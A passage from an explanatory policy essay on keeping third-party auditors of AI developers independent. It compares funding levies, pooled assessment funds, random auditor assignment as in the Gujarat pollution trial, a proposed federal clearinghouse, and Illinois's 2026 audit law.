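There is some evidence that these inspections change auditors' behaviour. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, including auditors in countries that did not let the PCAOB inspect them. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls.

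A levy removes only some conflicts of interest. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, since the levy funds only the body that inspects them. Staff can also move between that body and the audit firms. In 2018 prosecutors charged former PCAOB employees and KPMG partners over a scheme to give KPMG confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. A levy also protects against industry pressure better than political pressure, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the SEC must be able to remove the PCAOB's members at will.

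A pooled fund goes further by paying the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that developers contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At that rate, a company spending $19 billion would pay about $10 million and one spending $100 billion would pay $50 million. An independent non-profit would use the money to select and pay assessors, who would switch to assessing another company after a set period.

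The percentage would need adjusting, since a developer that rents its computers may have little capital spending. The bigger weakness is that companies could stop contributing. Koivula and Tlaie wanted the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund. They cited the Meridian Institute's independent management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent, but the Forum now manages that fund itself.

### Assigning the evaluator

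An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides the best evidence for changing who chooses the evaluator as well as who pays. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a trial published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to study 473 factories. Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a factory met the limit for soot and dust.

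The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories also reduced their pollution.

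The experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much random assignment contributed by itself. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than an AI model's tendency to deceive people. An AI version would need agreed tests and a second evaluator with enough access to repeat them. Random assignment also works poorly when few organisations are qualified, and METR is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

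The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar system for AI in the United States. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opted in, and decide which auditor examined which company. The government would oversee the audit firms, and private specialists would do the technical work.

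The proposal depends on companies choosing to join, and a developer that expects a bad report has the least reason to do so. Congress could require membership or reward it, for example with access to government contracts. The Federation of American Scientists also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence. That is a good reason to keep officials from writing the audit reports, but the White House might still influence a federal clearinghouse's choice of auditors.

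Companies have resisted this kind of assignment before. In 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board that would choose which credit-rating agency gave a new financial product its first rating, so that banks could not shop for a generous rating. The final law replaced this plan with a study, and the SEC never introduced the system. Opponents argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well. Repeated checks like those in Gujarat could reduce that problem, although they would add cost.

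### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit starting in 2028. The law, SB 315, was signed in July 2026 and is the first state law with such a requirement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits should give evaluators steadier work than the current pilots, but the auditors' independence will depend on who selects them and what other business they do with the developer.

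Financial auditing offers one possible standard. Since 2002, American law has barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, because Andersen had earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. A comparable rule for AI could bar a firm from auditing a developer if it helps train the developer's models or earns large sums from selling the developer's products. But it would not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.
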